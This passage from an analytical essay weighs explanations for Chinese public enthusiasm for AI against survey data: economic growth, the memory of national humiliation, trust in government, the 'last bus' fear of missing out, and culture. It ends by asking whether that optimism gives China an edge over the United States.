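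Their data cover science and technology in general, so the pattern may not hold for AI. Edelman's earlier poll found almost no difference in trust in AI between young and old in China. Perhaps growth makes older people more favourable to AI, and using it more does the same for the young.

Recent data also weaken this explanation. Edelman found that the share of people in China who expect the next generation to be better off fell by 13 points in one year, to 56%. House prices have collapsed and salaries have stagnated. Yet excitement about AI there barely changed between 2025 and 2026 in the Ipsos poll. Only 36% of Thais and 23% of South Koreans expect the next generation to be better off, but both publics are keen on AI.

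So people don't seem to need confidence in their country's future to like AI. Memories of past improvement might be enough. That would also fit South Korea, where older people remember a much poorer country. In the Ideas Letter essay, Xu offers another reason why China's economic troubles haven't turned the public against AI, which is that people don't think AI caused them.

### Pride and the memory of defeat

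Xu argues that China's history of foreign invasion still shapes how people there think about technology. The destruction of opium at Humen in 1839 led to war with Britain, and the period of invasions that followed is known in China as the Century of Humiliation. China was slow to industrialise and foreign powers plundered it. According to Xu, people conclude from this that a country must master new technology or suffer from other countries' mastery of it.

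Chinese schoolchildren learn a blunter version, that those who fall behind get beaten. Qian traces the phrase to a remark by Stalin in 1931, which Mao Zedong adapted in 1956. The old grievance also affects current disputes. When the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked in 2025 about getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", Xu was reminded of the opium trade.

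People reacted to new products with plenty of pride in Chinese AI but little wariness of foreign AI, although this explanation would lead one to expect both. Trust in companies follows a similar pattern. According to Edelman, 90% of people in China trust Chinese companies and an average of 73% trust foreign ones. The 17-point gap is about the same as in the United States (16) and much smaller than in Germany (29). Chinese respondents trust foreign companies more than Germans trust German ones (63%).

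These figures cover companies of every kind, and only about 300 people in each country answered the question. Trust in Chinese companies was already at 90%, which also left little room for a bigger difference. Still, the figures don't suggest that the Chinese public likes technology only when it is Chinese.

Comparisons with other countries give mixed support for this explanation. India and Indonesia were colonies, so many people there may also connect weakness in technology with foreign rule, but Thailand never became a colony.

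Successful middle-aged technology entrepreneurs told Xu about hunger, about eating meat once a year, and about earning $10 a month as university graduates. Their greatest fear about AI was that China could slide back into poverty and chaos by adopting it either too slowly or too fast. Xu found a mixture of nationalism, optimism and apathy among ordinary people. The memory of humiliation is probably a better explanation of why officials and founders think China must not slow down than of why a student likes Doubao.

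### Trust that the state will step in

In Edelman's survey, 86% of people in China trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States, 42% in Germany and 36% in Britain. Someone who expects the state to deal with dangerous products, like the parents who are comfortable with AI toys, has less reason to worry about AI.

The Chinese state has given people some grounds for this. In the first half of 2025 it issued as many national AI requirements as in the previous three years, according to figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, cited in The Ideas Letter. Xu also thinks that the state's crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, in the name of reducing inequality, has contained popular resentment of the rich. Many Americans direct that resentment at the owners of AI companies.

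Self-censorship may inflate the 86% figure. Subtracting Robinson and Tannenberg's highest estimate of it, 22 points, would leave 64%, still 25 points above the American figure. Edelman also leaves some politically sensitive questions out of its Chinese survey and has no Chinese data on whether people think the government is competent or ethical, so it is hard to know whether "trust" means that people think the government does its job well.

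People in China also trust nearly everything else more than Americans do. The difference is 29 points for business and 37 for the media. Their trust in AI could simply be part of a general readiness to trust institutions, or to tell pollsters that they trust them.

The five countries in the table rank in the same order on trust in government as on opinion of AI, but the match weakens when other countries are added. The Dutch (57%) and the Swedes (59%) trust their governments about as much as Thais do, yet they are very likely less keen on AI, since only 39% of people across Europe told Ipsos they were excited about it. In South Korea, 50% trust the government, only 11 points more than in the United States, but excitement about AI is 41 points higher. Trust in the state probably calms some fears in China, but it doesn't seem to produce enthusiasm by itself.

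### The last bus

Zilan Qian's explanation, the gloomiest, is that much of what looks like enthusiasm is a fear people learned in the 1990s.

China began to dismantle its planned economy in 1978 and formally committed itself to a "socialist market economy" in 1992. Many state factories couldn't survive competition. By 1997 the government had decided to keep the strategically important ones and let the others restructure, merge or fail, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs.

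The north-east, China's old industrial centre, suffered most. At one point Liaoning province was laying off nearly 1,700 workers a day. In Tiexi, a factory district in Shenyang, about half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

A state job in those days came with housing, medical care, childcare and a pension, all provided by the work unit, or *danwei*. Colleagues were also neighbours. Some people were born in the unit's clinic, went to its school and met their husband or wife at an event it organised. Workers who lost their jobs therefore lost most of their social world. They also lost their standing in a country where the state had always told them that workers were the masters.

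The state did try to help, with living allowances, retraining, tax breaks for firms that hired laid-off workers, and a guaranteed minimum income in the cities. It also expanded universities, partly to keep young people out of the job market for a few years. But the money was often too little or never arrived, and one local official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers. In 2004 and 2005, 24 million people entered the workforce but only 9 million new jobs appeared.

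Meanwhile, other parts of the country were getting rich. In the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, the economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, and the population rose from 20 million to 43 million. When some people prospered so visibly, it was easy to blame the others for not doing the same. In rural Liaoning, villagers told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find well-paid work abroad.

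This gave rise to what Xiang calls the last-bus mentality, the fear of missing out for good. The next opportunity brings no relief because, in Xiang's words, "every bus is the last bus". Qian argues in an Asterisk essay that this mentality began in the north-east and then spread to other regions and classes.

Around 2000, people in China rushed to learn English for fear of missing out. Schools taught it from an early age, and tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases together, a method called Crazy English. In the late 2010s, millions studied programming because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent paid so well, but they found fewer and fewer jobs when they graduated. Qian sees the AI courses of 2023 and the queues for OpenClaw as the latest cases of the same rush.

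People can adopt a useful technology partly because they fear being left behind. Mobile payment is convenient, but someone who refuses to use it will struggle to pay in most shops. Qian thinks most people in China expect AI to become just as hard to avoid, so they learn to use it whether or not they like what it will do to their jobs. In one survey Qian cites, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs.

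This account explains well why people who share a fear might behave differently in China and the United States. Americans who want to regulate or pause AI believe that somebody can still steer it. Chinese workers in the 1990s had no way to stop the reforms, and the state has described each change since then as inevitable. People who think they can't stop AI have good reason to get ahead of their neighbours in using it. China's limits on independent organisations make the belief that they can't stop it fairly realistic.

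The polls support Qian only in part. The global edition of Edelman's survey, Edelman (2026), splits by income the people who expect generative AI to leave them behind:

| Expect AI to leave people like them behind | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| Germany | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Britain | 71% | 60% | 38% |
| United States | 65% | 50% | 47% |

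At every level of income, people in China are much less likely than people in the West to expect to be left behind. If fear of being left behind were the main reason for Chinese enthusiasm, one would expect the opposite. Qian could reply that the question measures expectations, not fear, and that people who now expect to be fine may have taken up AI because they were afraid. The survey by Tencent and Fudan University fits this reply well, because its most skilled users were both more anxious than beginners and more confident that they could adapt.

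Age and geography are also reasons to doubt how much the layoffs matter. The north-east had only about 8.5% of China's population in 2000, and most users of generative AI are under 40, so they were children in the late 1990s or not yet born. They could have learned the lesson from parents, teachers and the official press. But if they learned it from their own exams and job-hunting, the layoffs may be less important than the competition that young people face now. People in India, Indonesia and Thailand also like AI without having lived through these layoffs.

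Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, especially among people who benefited from the reforms. The last-bus mentality explains how quickly people take up new tools, and why so many are both excited and nervous, better than it explains why they say AI does more good than harm.

### Culture, religion and science fiction

Some writers look to fiction for an explanation. Xu writes in The Ideas Letter that when Americans imagine AI, they think of the killer robot in *The Terminator* or the rogue program in the latest *Mission: Impossible* films. She traces the fear of thinking machines to *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), which appeared as factories were changing English life.

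Chinese science fiction has more often been about national strength. In 1902 the exiled reformer Liang Qichao began a novel set in 2062, in which foreign leaders come to celebrate a prosperous China and a huge international audience understands a lecture in Chinese. In recent films based on Liu Cixin's stories, people use science and enormous engineering projects to survive the threat of extinction.

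The contrast is weak evidence, because Xu chose the examples and counterexamples are easy to find. *Star Trek*, for instance, is an American series, yet some analysts use its name for China's optimistic attitude and "Black Mirror" for the Western one. Films may also reflect existing attitudes to technology rather than cause them, and nobody seems to have shown that Chinese people who watch more of these films like AI more.

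Religion doesn't explain the difference either. India is mostly Hindu, Indonesia mostly Muslim and Thailand mostly Buddhist, so a favourable view of AI doesn't depend on any one faith. Shan and Chua also found that young people in mainland China were clearly more positive about science and technology than those in Hong Kong and Taiwan, who share much of the same cultural and religious tradition. The cause must be a present-day difference between these societies, such as their wealth, their politics or how recently they grew rich.

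Psychologists often describe China as collectivist, meaning that people put the group first, and Western countries as individualist. Brauner and colleagues suggested that this difference might make Chinese people more favourable to AI than Germans. They compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany, recruited through the researchers' own social networks. A Chinese graduate student sent the survey to friends, colleagues and relatives. Most respondents in both groups were young and well educated.

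Each person rated 15 out of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as raising the standard of living or destroying humanity. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the average results were:

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | +11.9% | +22.2% |
| How risky it is | +3.5% | +18.4% |
| How useful it is | +21.5% | +7.1% |
| How good it is overall | +19.7% | −11.9% |

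All the differences except the first were statistically significant. The Chinese participants were more positive about the same imagined futures, but when they judged whether something was good overall, they gave its risks about as much weight as its benefits. The Germans gave the benefits about twice as much weight as the risks.

But the study also included a standard questionnaire on general attitudes to AI, and the two groups hardly differed on it. Positive attitudes averaged 4.34 in the Chinese group and 4.32 in the German one. The Germans scored slightly higher on negative attitudes, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

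The study had so few participants that only about a dozen people from each country rated any one statement, so comparisons of single statements, some of which look dramatic, are close to worthless. Brauner and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it can't separate culture from income, politics or the news people read. They also cite a much larger survey of 20 countries that included measures of national culture. In that survey, age, sex and education were the main predictors of opinions of AI, and men, younger people and the better educated were more positive.

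### Is optimism an advantage for China?

Some analysts think China's enthusiasm for AI, whatever its cause, will help it compete with the United States. The World Economic Forum (2025) says a "culture of techno-optimism", coordinated institutions and prepared regulators have let AI spread in China at unprecedented speed. Shan and Chua call young people's optimism a possible "strategic asset" because it reduces resistance to the state's plans for technology.

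The claim assumes that using AI widely matters more than inventing it. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a technology researcher at MIT, argues that a model with perfect test scores has limited use if it stays in a laboratory. He thinks American companies will continue to lead in innovation but that AI may spread more slowly through the American economy. An older article in China Leadership Monitor also argued that the ability to spread AI matters most, but that China had trouble putting new technology to use.

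Qian doubts that the enthusiasm is much of an advantage. People who adopt AI out of fear will buy poor courses, fall for scams and install software that puts their data at risk, and companies will rush to make more products than anyone needs. Qian also writes that the government "benefits from the momentum but cannot meaningfully control the direction". People ignored its warnings about OpenClaw, for example.

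These arguments are partly about different things. Fear can spread a technology quickly and still waste a lot of money, and a country may gain from a rush that disappoints many of the people in it. The surplus of programmers was hard on graduates, for example, but it presumably made hiring easier for companies like ByteDance. Qian also gives little evidence of how large the waste is, beyond the course sales and the OpenClaw queues.

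Comparisons with other countries suggest that public optimism gives China only a limited advantage in AI. People in India, Indonesia and Thailand are nearly as favourable to AI as people in China, but none of these countries has a comparable AI industry. American companies build the most capable models, although most Americans are unenthusiastic about AI. Public optimism may help companies find users and avoid some local opposition, but they still need engineers, chips and money.

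Public support for AI in China may not last. Qian believes many people there are learning AI mainly to protect their jobs. If that is right, losing those jobs anyway would give them less reason to support it.
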